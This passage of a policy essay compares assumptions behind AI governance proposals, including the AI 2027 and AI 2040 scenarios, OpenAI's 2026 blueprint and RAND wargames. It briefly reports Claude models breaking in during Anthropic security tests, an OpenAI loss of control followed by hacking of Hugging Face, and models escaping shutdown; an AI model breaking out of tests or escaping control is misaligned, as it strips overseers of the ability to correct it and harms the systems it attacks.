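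Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the scenario format itself favours their opponents. AI 2027's authors keep asking what the world will look like in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025. Their opponents then ask about 2035 or 2045, and treat the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of forecasting makes sense only if technology drives events. They believe that institutional and political choices will determine how AI changes society, and that nobody can predict those choices.

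Kokotajlo's record supports them. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, and its predictions about the technology proved very accurate. He later acknowledged that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. A scenario needs a sequence of events, and it is much easier to build one from new models released every few months than from a slow change in how hospitals keep records.

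Alexander has a good answer, though. He couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to say when they expected AI to transform the world, so he had to guess 50 to 100 years from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity. A view without dates is hard to test, and a government has to plan for some date. He adds that even a crisis 50 years away may need preparation now. The joint essay weakens the claim that dated forecasts belong to one worldview, because Narayanan and Kapoor signed one about early 2029 and added their own about the next 50 years.

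### Agreeing on policies for different reasons

The six policy agreements, reached despite worldviews that seem hard to reconcile, resemble those the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who disagree about principles can still agree on a particular outcome if they don't insist on agreeing about why. For example, people who want to protect an endangered species for its own sake can vote for the same law as people who want to protect it for its usefulness to humans. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021), proposing that researchers worried about present harms and researchers worried about long-term ones cooperate on policies that help with both, without first settling which harms matter more.

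Both sides agree in Asterisk that nobody should rely on alignment as the only defence against dangerous AI, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that other controls, such as monitoring and limited access, can provide much of the protection. The AI 2027 team accepts that for weaker systems, but they expect such controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider solving alignment essential. Both reasons support funding research on alignment and on other controls today. They would lead to different decisions about how to divide the money, or about what to do with a system that had good controls but doubtful alignment.

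Sunstein thought silence about reasons was useful because it lets people work together without attacking one another's deepest commitments. This suggests that exposing premises can do harm. If officials had to explain why they wanted audits, some might discover that they wanted them for incompatible purposes, and their agreement could collapse.

California's 2024 AI safety bill suggests that leaving assumptions unstated has drawbacks too. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, many of the scholars who opposed the bill thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority, because the justifications convinced nobody who rejected the bill's unstated premises. Narayanan and Kapoor were neither neutral nor supporters of the bill, so their account is one-sided. Still, opponents evidently noticed the premises even though they were unstated.

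Both sides can support a policy when each has a sufficient reason of its own. Whistleblower protection helps whether a company is hiding an intelligence explosion or ordinary negligence, so the two sides can state their different premises and still agree on it. The Knight Institute essay explains that nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is normal technology, it concentrates the market in a few firms and creates single points of failure. Releasing powerful models openly has the opposite benefits and risks. The joint essay lists neither policy among its agreements. A compromise between the two policies might satisfy nobody, and vague wording would only postpone the argument until someone had to enforce the law.

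The agreements most likely to break when their premises are exposed are therefore those that would have broken anyway, but the timing matters. A legislature can require companies to report on safety without deciding which future it fears. It will have to decide more when it sets the details, such as whether the rule covers models a company uses only internally. People who fear a secret intelligence explosion would see covering those models as the main point of the law, while people who locate the risk in deployment to the public might see it as an expensive extra.

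### Measures that could tell the two futures apart

At the end of the joint essay, its authors said they were working together on metrics that would show which future was approaching. The nearest published work is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), the project behind the App Store experiment. Its authors include Kapoor, Narayanan and Helen Toner, but nobody who wrote AI 2027. According to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, CRUX plans to run a new experiment every one to two months, in areas including AI research and governance.

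CRUX gives agents a small number of long, messy tasks in real settings, lets people help them past incidental obstacles and studies the records closely. Kapoor and colleagues want to find the most AI can do under favourable conditions, as a warning of what may soon become common. They acknowledge that one success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. The results are also hard to use in the dispute with AI 2027, because both sides expect capabilities to keep rising, and an agent publishing an app is consistent with either side's view of the future.

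A better measure would be how long the practice takes to spread after the first demonstration. If hundreds of firms let agents publish their apps within a few months, the outside limits are weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor think. If the spread takes ten years even though the agents work well, AI 2027 underestimates those limits, at least for ordinary firms. Researchers would have to count finished work in regular use, because counting people with access would repeat the confusion over doctors.

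*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes indicators that separate the two questions. For the "takeoff crux", which is whether AI can shorten the time needed to develop better AI, it suggests tracking the share of AI research tasks that AI has substantially automated and how much AI contributes to new research directions. For the "diffusion crux", it suggests tracking how far adoption goes beyond pilot projects and whether productivity rises across the economy. It warns against treating any of these indicators as a trip wire for a fixed response.

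Statistical agencies can collect most of the figures on diffusion. The figures on research are harder to get, because they describe work inside a few companies that can withhold them, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

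## Five proposals for governing AI, taken apart by their assumptions

Legislators have to choose among proposals for governing AI before anyone can tell from such figures which future is coming, but they can still ask what each proposal needs in order to work. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines five American proposals this way. Mina Narayanan, who led this CSET study, is not the Arvind Narayanan who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology". The method resembles assumption-based planning, but the researchers examined other people's plans and identified the assumptions without suggesting signposts or hedges.

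The oldest of the five is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper in which 24 scholars recommended safety standards, reporting duties and licences for the most capable models. A month later, the AI Now Institute and two other campaign groups published *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which concentrates on consumer protection and competition. OpenAI described its internal safeguards in October 2023, before an AI safety summit in Britain. California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it that September. In April 2024, four US senators, including Mitt Romney, published a short framework aimed at extreme risks such as biological and nuclear weapons.

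### From four questions to a list of assumptions

Narayanan and colleagues break each proposal into its answers to four questions: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. For SB 1047, the "why" includes reducing the risk of mass casualties and similar harms, and the "what" includes how companies develop frontier models. The "who" includes outside auditors, and the "how" includes a report on whether the developer has complied with the law.

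The researchers then ask what must be true for these parts to work together. Comparing "who" with "how" shows whether the people named in a proposal exist and can do the job it gives them. SB 1047, for example, needed auditors with enough skill and access. Comparing "why" and "what" with "how" shows whether the tools would achieve the purpose. For SB 1047, complying with the rules had to make mass casualties less likely. Either condition can fail without the other, since even excellent auditors could be checking protocols that don't prevent harm. The "why" also raises the questions of which risks matter and who should have the main responsibility for oversight.

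| Assumption | Proposals that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Standards or frameworks for managing risk are necessary | 5 of 5 |
| Developers, users and government must share information | 5 of 5 |
| Company disclosures about AI development are useful | 5 of 5 |
| Government has the talent for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 of 5 |
| Outside auditors exist and can audit AI systems | 4 of 5 |
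| Developers can turn general guidance into practice | 4 of 5 |
| People can identify and track risks before they cause harm | 4 of 5 |
| Incident reporting frameworks are necessary | 3 of 5 |
| Particular techniques work, such as watermarking or preventing the theft of models | 2 or 3 of 5 each |
| Developers can shut a model down completely | 1 of 5 |

The unanimous results are the least surprising, because anyone who recommends disclosures presumably thinks they are useful. These rows mostly record what the proposals recommend. They also group quite different things. SB 1047 would have required developers to send their safety protocols to California's attorney general. OpenAI's 2023 proposal counts as favouring disclosure because the company publishes documents explaining how its systems work and planned to tell other AI companies about weaknesses it found.

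The rows about talent and auditors are closer to the usual meaning of "unstated assumption", because people can easily assign a task to auditors without checking whether any exist.

Narayanan and colleagues conclude from the uneven support for particular techniques that there is no consensus on what works. This doesn't quite follow under their own rules, because a blank cell in their tables means that a proposal doesn't explicitly address an assumption, not that its authors reject it. For example, three proposals assume that developers can prevent model theft, while the scholars and the campaign groups don't discuss it. They might think theft is unimportant, or important but unsolvable for now, as the CSET researchers point out. The senators' framework is also much shorter than the others, so it was likely to leave more cells blank. The tables show that the proposals emphasise different techniques,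 but this doesn't establish that their authors disagree.

Only SB 1047 relies on the shutdown assumption, which is less demanding than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. The bill defined a full shutdown as covering training and the copies under the developer's control, so a developer didn't have to be able to switch off a stolen or downloaded copy. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it also means a shutdown wouldn't stop a model that had already escaped.

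### Investing in what the proposals share

The study's main policy advice is to invest in the assumptions that many proposals share. If four of five plans need auditors, a government that helps train auditors before choosing a plan has probably done something useful whichever one it adopts. Narayanan and colleagues also predicted that shared assumptions would outlast the proposals that contain them, and so far they have been right about auditors. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits, that a draft federal bill would license organisations to perform them, and that Virginia is studying the idea.

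Four of the proposals assumed they could rely on an auditing industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that auditing in the full sense, meaning rigorous outside checks with deep access to a company's private information, did not yet exist for frontier AI. Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary customers have, and there were no generally accepted criteria for an audit. Brundage and colleagues want such audits to become routine, so they had no obvious reason to understate the industry's progress. They did count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

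The advice can still be sound when an assumption is false, because an assumption that is already true needs no investment. But money must be able to make the assumption true. The study's appendix separates assumptions about capacity from those about facts, mechanisms and values, and the advice fits assumptions about capacity best. A government can pay to train auditors. It can also pay for research into whether tests reveal dangerous behaviour, but it may learn that they don't.

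Illinois is trying to make the assumption true in another way, by requiring audits before there are enough auditors. Opponents of the law called this premature. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that the duty doesn't begin until 2028 and that the law will encourage people to become auditors. It adds that the audits are modest, since they check only whether a company follows its own published safety framework. These are good points, but the article also acknowledges that some companies' commitments are too vague to audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring more audits than auditors can properly do encourages them to cut corners.

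The assumption about government talent has fared worse. The federal unit that tests new models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed in the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader. One director had lasted days and the next a few months. According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the center's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what it would need. The advice to invest looks sound, but getting Congress to act on it is difficult.

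Information sharing, which all five proposals depend on, is a harder case. Narayanan and colleagues suggest paying for research on better channels. But in June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but still hadn't released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI's parent agency, NIST, still lists some of its work, including draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. Research funding would not have changed officials' decisions to withhold the rest, because they already had channels for sharing it and chose not to use them.

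Counting proposals also doesn't show how much an investment would help. Suppose a plan needs both auditors, who have a 50% chance of being ready in time, and tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, which have a 30% chance of working. If the two are independent, the plan has a 15% chance of success. Spending that raised the auditors' chance to 90% would raise the plan's to 27%. Spending that raised the tests' chance to 60% would raise the plan's to 30%, which is slightly better, even if fewer proposals mentioned tests. The appendix notes that assumptions must hold in combination but leaves the analysis for later work.

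The sample also limits the advice because it is small and selective. The researchers chose five proposals that recommended concrete action, nearly all of it aimed at frontier models, so a proposal for the government to do very little was unlikely to be included. Yet in September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, as ABC News reported. Auditors may have little to do under such a pact, although the government would still need skilled staff to check whether companies were keeping their promises.

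All five proposals are also American, so comparing them is a poor way to find assumptions that Americans share. One such assumption may be that rules for American companies cover most of the danger. But in an August letter to the Commerce Department, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind the American frontier.

### The method applied to OpenAI's 2026 blueprint

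OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law, appeared on 2 June 2026, too late to be included in the CSET study, but the same four questions apply to it.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Why govern? | To reduce severe risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and recursive self-improvement |
| What to govern? | The most capable models and the companies that build them |
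| Who governs? | Congress, CAISI, developers, and outside assessors |
| How to govern? | Evaluation by CAISI before public release, annual audits, published safety reports, incident reporting, and a federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks |

CAISI could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

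The plan needs the same two kinds of capacity as most of the earlier proposals, a skilled government and an auditing industry. OpenAI acknowledges this by asking Congress to fund CAISI before giving it new duties, and by proposing that CAISI certify assessors and help pay for their growth. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision commentary under the same title as the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In it, Khan questions why the assessors should be private at all. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the work, perhaps sooner, and they wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they assess. OpenAI gives no reason for preferring private assessors. The advice to invest in shared assumptions has a weakness here, because money spent on building a private auditing industry makes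 the government option less likely.

OpenAI does argue for another premise, that the states have reached a consensus which Congress can adopt. It calls this "reverse federalism" and cites laws or bills in California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) supports the claim, describing the three laws as "substantially harmonized". But OpenAI's minimum requirements include annual audits, and according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois audit requirement has no equivalent in the other two states. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but negotiators later removed it. So the states agree on disclosure but not on audits. This weakens OpenAI's argument more than its plan, because Congress could require audits without a consensus among the states.

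Three other premises are load-bearing, and OpenAI doesn't defend them.

One assumption, which the imaginary audit plan shared, is that public release is the right time for the mandatory check. Narayanan and colleagues had already noticed that OpenAI's 2023 proposal stood out for assuming that companies can best manage risks at deployment. Under the 2026 version, outside assessors would also periodically look at powerful models that a company uses internally, but the only evaluation required before a model can be used is still tied to public release. An evaluation at that point does nothing about harm during a company's own work, such as the four break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's security tests. In July, FedScoop quoted Obernolte on "the loss of control at OpenAI and subsequent hacking of Hugging Face", a site that hosts AI models. He concluded that CAISI's mission was urgent.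 If a model can do damage before its release, CAISI will also need to see it earlier.

The plan also depends on publicity and the threat of lawsuits to stop a company from releasing a model that CAISI has found dangerous. OpenAI's reasons for not wanting a single gatekeeper aren't evidence that a company would hold back without one. A published warning might well frighten off customers and insurers, and it would help anyone who later sued. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because liability can't undo them. The missed-deadline rule makes the problem worse, since the check would be weakest when CAISI was most overworked. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a stronger check that would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

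The last premise is about timing. OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". This could mean once Congress has passed the law, or once CAISI and the assessors can do what it requires. Khan warns that under the first reading, state laws could disappear years before their replacement works. Some of the delay would come from measurement. OpenAI wants governments to track recursive self-improvement but admits that governments have no reliable way to measure it. METR's estimate for Anthropic, with its wide range and redacted evidence, suggests how rough a first attempt might be.

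Congress could avoid relying on this premise by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had met stated conditions, such as finishing a year of evaluations on time. Asking the four CSET questions would not have led anyone to that clause. Narayanan and colleagues left out a fifth question, when to govern, because the proposals they studied rarely discussed the order of their steps. In OpenAI's plan, the order determines whether there is a period with no working rules. Writing the plan as a story with dates would make that gap hard to miss.

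## Testing a policy by writing out what happens next

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, describes a test for AI policies called scenario scrutiny. The writer tells a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking after each event what happens next. The writer also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every government, company and person has already made the moves that serve them best, given what everyone else is doing. If someone could gain by cheating and doesn't, the writer needs to explain why. Unlike a premortem, which starts from failure and looks for causes, scenario scrutiny starts from success and checks whether anyone can write a believable route to it.

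Suppose Congress passes OpenAI's blueprint in January 2027 and the state laws lapse the same day. CAISI spends the year hiring. In October, three companies submit models within two weeks. CAISI can finish only one evaluation before its deadline, so the other two models go on sale unchecked, as the plan allows. Khan had already spotted the gap between the old laws and the new ones. Writing out the companies' choices also reveals that a company expecting a bad report gains by submitting its model when CAISI is busiest.

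One reader of the essay objected that national leaders often act out of ego or on a whim, so a story in which everyone pursues their interests could be less realistic. The AI Futures Project accepts that people miscalculate and fail to coordinate, but wants the writer to say when this happens. That rule is sensible because it gives readers a premise they can dispute, such as "the president is too proud to sign", which they don't get if the president simply never considers signing.

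A plan that passes this test may still be bad. The project compares the story to the blueprint and cost estimates a builder submits with a bid. These don't win the contract, but they make hopeless bids easier to reject.

### Six weaknesses in a plan

The simplest of the six weaknesses listed in the essay is the "applause light", a proposal made mostly of values that nobody opposes. Someone might call for democratic, multinational development of AGI (human-level AI that can do all knowledge work) without having thought about which countries would vote or on what. They would realize this when they tried to write out what happens at the first meeting.

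When a policy rests on a bad analogy, writing out what happens next takes a little longer to expose the flaw. Politicians propose retraining because workers displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of work. In a story where AI does all knowledge work, office staff might retrain for manual jobs, and the writer must then decide how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do those jobs too.

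Some plans have consequences that their supporters never examine. "Beat China to AGI" is a common goal, and the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern asking what the winner would do during a one-year lead. The winner could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a licence, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. These are different policies, and the goal is compatible with all of them. Other plans rest on optimistic assumptions about incentives. The usual example is a treaty whose author forgets that the signatories would otherwise be racing and so will look for ways out.

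A plan can also miss the main problem. The essay's example is legal liability for AI companies, applied to the AI 2027 scenario. In that scenario, the AI company OpenBrain is using an AI called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold and doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead, and the threat of a lawsuit barely affects that choice.

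This example is weaker evidence against liability than it seems, because the critic chose the scenario. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a race like this one and a 40% chance of a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. If liability changes nothing in the first but cuts the chance of a disaster from 20% to 10% in the second, it lowers the overall chance of disaster by 4 percentage points (0.4 × 10), despite having no effect in the more likely scenario. The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It says scenario scrutiny suits grand plans best, and suggests that supporters of a modest policy write a scenario in which the policy matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to contrive events to reach it.

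The remaining weakness is inconsistency, which the project illustrates with its own work. In its draft of a new scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that neither country could easily rely on the agreement without technology to verify that the other was keeping it, and much of that technology didn't exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. The change also altered what they thought governments should do now.

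Writing out the story showed when work on verification would have to start. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the technology would take one or two years to get ready. The two countries reach a deal in 2029 in the finished scenario, so the work would have to start by 2027 or 2028. Anyone who listed what an arms treaty needs would have named verification without the story, but they could have missed that the work has to start before the treaty is reached.

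### AI 2040 and its premises

The October essay promised that the project's next scenario would recommend a course of action. The AI Futures Project released that scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* says it applies scenario scrutiny to its own plan, and it describes itself as primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. Only adopting the plan is a recommendation, though; the events that follow are meant as predictions of what adoption would cause. More than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics serve as the "policy playbook" that the essay also promised.

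In the story, the two countries declare their computing power and pause the training of new models. When training resumes, companies must open their research to one another and to governments, and stay under a capability limit that rises at the same pace in both countries. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project's announcement says it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

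*AI 2040* states several of its premises near the beginning. The first is that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. The second is that whoever leads the race won't be far ahead and won't slow down alone. The third is that if the race continues, people will lose control of their AI systems, and even if they don't, a tiny group will hold enormous power. A reader who rejects the first premise has little reason to want such a drastic deal, and can discover this within a few minutes of starting to read.

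Another, less obvious premise of the plan is that inspectors can find nearly all existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten gives the project's estimate as 98.5%, and adds that a country training AI in secret on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that percentage. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power makes an intelligence explosion go 6 times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, a cut by a factor of k slows it by

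k^(log₁₀ 6) ≈ k^0.78

With 1.5% of its earlier computing power, a project would take about 26 years to complete an explosion that would have taken one year. If inspectors found only 90% of the chips, it would take six years, and the secret project would finish well before 2040. Even with 98.5% found, the low end of Larsen's range gives about ten years, which is close to the eleven that the deal has to last. The project's own model is more detailed than this, but the outcome clearly depends on the premise that inspectors find nearly all the chips.

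The writers exempted the United States from their own test. In Astral Codex Ten's account, written by a contributor to the scenario, America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals behave believably and cheat when it benefits them. The writers expect the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly, but the story doesn't have to show how Washington overcomes that opposition. This is a reasonable way to work out what a government should aim for, but it means the scenario can't show that an American government would sign the deal.

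Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan fails here. China would want the deal because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and the US would reject it for the same reasons. China would see a deal that kept America's lead as containment. A reader who commented on the announcement found two more political premises that the plan hadn't listed: that by 2028 politicians will see AI as a race with China, and that the government won't take over the AI companies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each side could monitor and punish the other but provides no decision procedures. All three objections concern politics, which Larsen says the team understands much less well than AI.

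Tom Davidson's objection, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that the plan lets countries keep building data centres while restricting what they do with them. If the deal collapsed and the restrictions ended, all that computing power could drive a very fast intelligence explosion. Plan A already addresses this danger with "mutually assured compute destruction". China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, within reach of the other's forces. If the deal fails, each side is supposed to destroy its own chips rather than let the other seize them.

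*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Larsen thinks the building programme makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat, verification is reliable and the destruction scheme works. The summary also goes through seven ways the plan could fail, and answers several of them by saying that the status quo is worse. The case for the plan therefore also depends on how dangerous the status quo is, and people who agree on every detail of the treaty could still disagree about whether to sign it. Suppose the deal has a 40% chance of collapsing and removes all risk if it holds. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 70% without a deal and 80% after a collapse should support the plan, because it lowers the risk to 32% (0.4 × 80%). Someone who puts those risks at 10% and 40% should oppose it, because it raises the risk to 16%.

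Some evidence suggests that writing the scenario changed its authors' minds. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* lists conclusions that one of them would have liked to explain to himself before they started, including that the collapse of the deal is a bigger risk than secret projects and gets too little attention. But this is one author's account of his own exercise, and nobody has compared plans that were tested by writing scenarios with similar plans that weren't.

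### Letting other people play the rivals

A writer who controls every character can unintentionally make them cooperate. In a tabletop exercise, a different person plays each part and pursues that part's goals, so the person playing China has no interest in saving the American player's plan. The AI Futures Project runs such an exercise and values it because the stories it produces are roughly in equilibrium.

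RAND has used a related format for decades. In the first half of 1995, it ran six sessions of a game about a future conflict between Iran and the United States, fought partly through attacks on information systems. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* says the method, called "The Day After…", had already been used to study nuclear proliferation. Its successor is a series of games about AI called Infinite Potential. In an earlier report, RAND said the players act as the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. They receive a crisis scenario and must recommend a response. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 games in one year, using nine scenarios.

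*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., November 2026) reports on 26 of the games, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In the two scenarios used, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", AGI, which the report calls hypothetical, severely disrupts the economy. The assumption that existing safety nets would cope failed most consistently. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job very quickly. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

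Because this happened across so many groups, one forceful player can't explain it. But every group started from a story in which AI had already caused a crisis, so their agreement isn't evidence of how likely such a crisis is. Repeating a game also can't correct a mistake in its scenario. And if all the players advise the same government, as in the earlier format, whoever wrote the scenario decides what China or the AI companies do, so the game tests that government's options more than its rivals' incentives.

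Games are better at finding gaps that matter however likely the scenario is. *The Rise of the Futurists*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper, gives the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. The exercise showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal officials would clash, problems that were real even though the attack was invented. RAND's finding about safety nets could be useful in the same way if officials check it against how quickly unemployment offices can process claims.

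Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that when the results of similar exercises inside AI companies become public, news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, on the grounds that serious people wouldn't rehearse for something unreal. He says American debates about cyberattacks have followed this pattern for thirty years.

### Why detailed stories convince people

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. For any events A and B, P(A and B) can't exceed P(A), because A happens whenever both happen. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

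Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiment in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Some critics reply that people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". That reply works less well for another of their experiments, in which nobody saw both versions. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a separate group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities,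 apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

*AI 2040* has the same structure. "America and China sign a treaty in 2029" sounds unlikely on its own. It sounds more believable after an account of the alarming events that push them into it, even though the longer story must be less probable. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem and cites the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it. Writers are susceptible too, since they spend months imagining the events.

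Some critics find events in the scenario far-fetched. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz replies that a future without any unlikely events would be even less likely. He is right, but this only justifies including some unlikely events and gives no reason to expect the particular ones in the scenario.

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings paper, covers these dangers more broadly. It uses the word "futurethink" for making predictions about new technology from fictional scenarios. It argues that futurethink can help, because people who consider only outcomes with known probabilities tend to treat small probabilities as zero. But it warns that officials who start from one scenario tend to anchor on it, keeping their later estimates too close to it, and that frightening scenarios make people ignore probability altogether. It cites a finding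 that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for that attack encouraged the government to keep its weapons ready to launch immediately, which made an accidental war more likely.

Their advice on plausibility has held up less well than their warnings. They recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future" that avoids heroic assumptions about technology and keeps to existing capabilities. A writer who followed that rule in 2020 would have left out AI solving a Millennium problem. The rule still makes sense for institutions, which change more slowly. *AI 2040* breaks it most clearly by depicting an unusually wise American government.

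The AI Futures Project calls anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario. It advises people to choose policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and to write many scenarios. Larsen has asked for rival scenarios about an indefinite halt to AI progress, domestic regulation before any treaty, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international AI laboratory. The advice is good, although Montgomery and Nelson found that decision-makers often anchor on one scenario even when they have several. Larsen says nobody has yet publicly worked out a competing plan in nearly as much depth, so a politician comparing plans would be weighing one vivid story against several abstract proposals. A scenario can also reach a large audience. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read AI 2027, including the American vice-president.

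Stories also make it hard to tell which details matter. In *AI 2040*, the companies resume training in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal their models. Larsen said the day after publication that the plan doesn't depend on that date, because the companies could wait, but that it is "somewhat loadbearing" that everyone can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. The story also has every American receiving a dividend worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Those figures are easy to remember and mock, and they depend on an economic model that Larsen describes as "relatively scrappy". Astral Codex Ten says that even the intelligence explosion soon after the handover to AI in 2040 is included "just for narrative flow", and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AI systems advised it.

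The project addresses this by putting confidence levels and supporting arguments in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, and by giving busy officials a short list of the main ideas. This helps readers who look up the details, but an official with an hour to spare would get more from a single page listing the events the plan requires, each with a probability and the date by which it must happen.

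## Shared vocabularies in nuclear strategy, intelligence and climate research

Officials can compare rival plans for AI only if the plans use words in the same way. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) argues that at present they don't, and that strategists had similar trouble with nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. Over about fifteen years, researchers at RAND and elsewhere came up with terms such as "deterrence", "second-strike capability" and "crisis stability". Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, thinks these terms made nuclear governance possible and that AI policy has no comparable vocabulary.

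### What the nuclear terms let people argue about

Two nuclear powers have crisis stability if neither would gain by striking first. Suppose each has 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a missile in its silo. A country that fires everything destroys 50 missiles and then faces the other 50 with none of its own. If every missile carries ten warheads instead, 20 missiles can deliver 200 warheads, enough to destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles, and the attacker still has 80 left. Neither country has built another missile, but each now has a strong reason to fire first in a crisis and knows that the other does too.

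This idea meant that a general could not defend the new missile simply by showing that it made his own side stronger. Critics could accept that claim and still oppose the missile because it made war more likely. The idea also explained the seemingly perverse policy of welcoming an enemy's efforts to protect its own missiles. An enemy that is sure of its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to hit back after a surprise attack, has less reason to fire early.

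These terms also rest on assumptions. The example has only two sides, and each can count the other's missiles and acts rationally. Wallsten acknowledges that the strategists developed their ideas for two main powers with roughly visible arsenals, partly because the game theory of the 1950s could handle little else. He also cites a history of RAND that blames RAND's assumption of rational behaviour for catastrophic miscalculations, most notably in Vietnam.

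It is hard to tell whether the vocabulary caused the policy or followed it. Wallsten concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without RAND, and his own chronology gives some reason for doubt. Bernard Brodie described deterrence as historically new in 1945, three years before RAND became an independent institute, so the central idea didn't need fifteen years of institutional support. Wallsten writes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was built on the strategists' concepts, but a government with nuclear weapons could want to stop others from getting them without any theory of second strikes. The terms probably had more influence on narrower decisions, such as where to base bombers, because there they gave planners something to measure.

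### Four meanings of "AI safety"

Wallsten's main evidence of confusion about AI is that people use "AI safety" to mean at least four things. Some researchers mean alignment, and others mean testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Engineers mean the reliability of systems already in use, while policy specialists mean designing institutions to govern frontier AI.

Suppose a law required every developer to publish a "safety report". The first group would expect evidence about what goals a model pursues, the second would expect an assessment of whether it could help someone build a weapon, and the third would expect failure rates in hospitals. The fourth would want to know who has the power to stop a release. A company could write an honest report for one group that contained nothing the other three could use.

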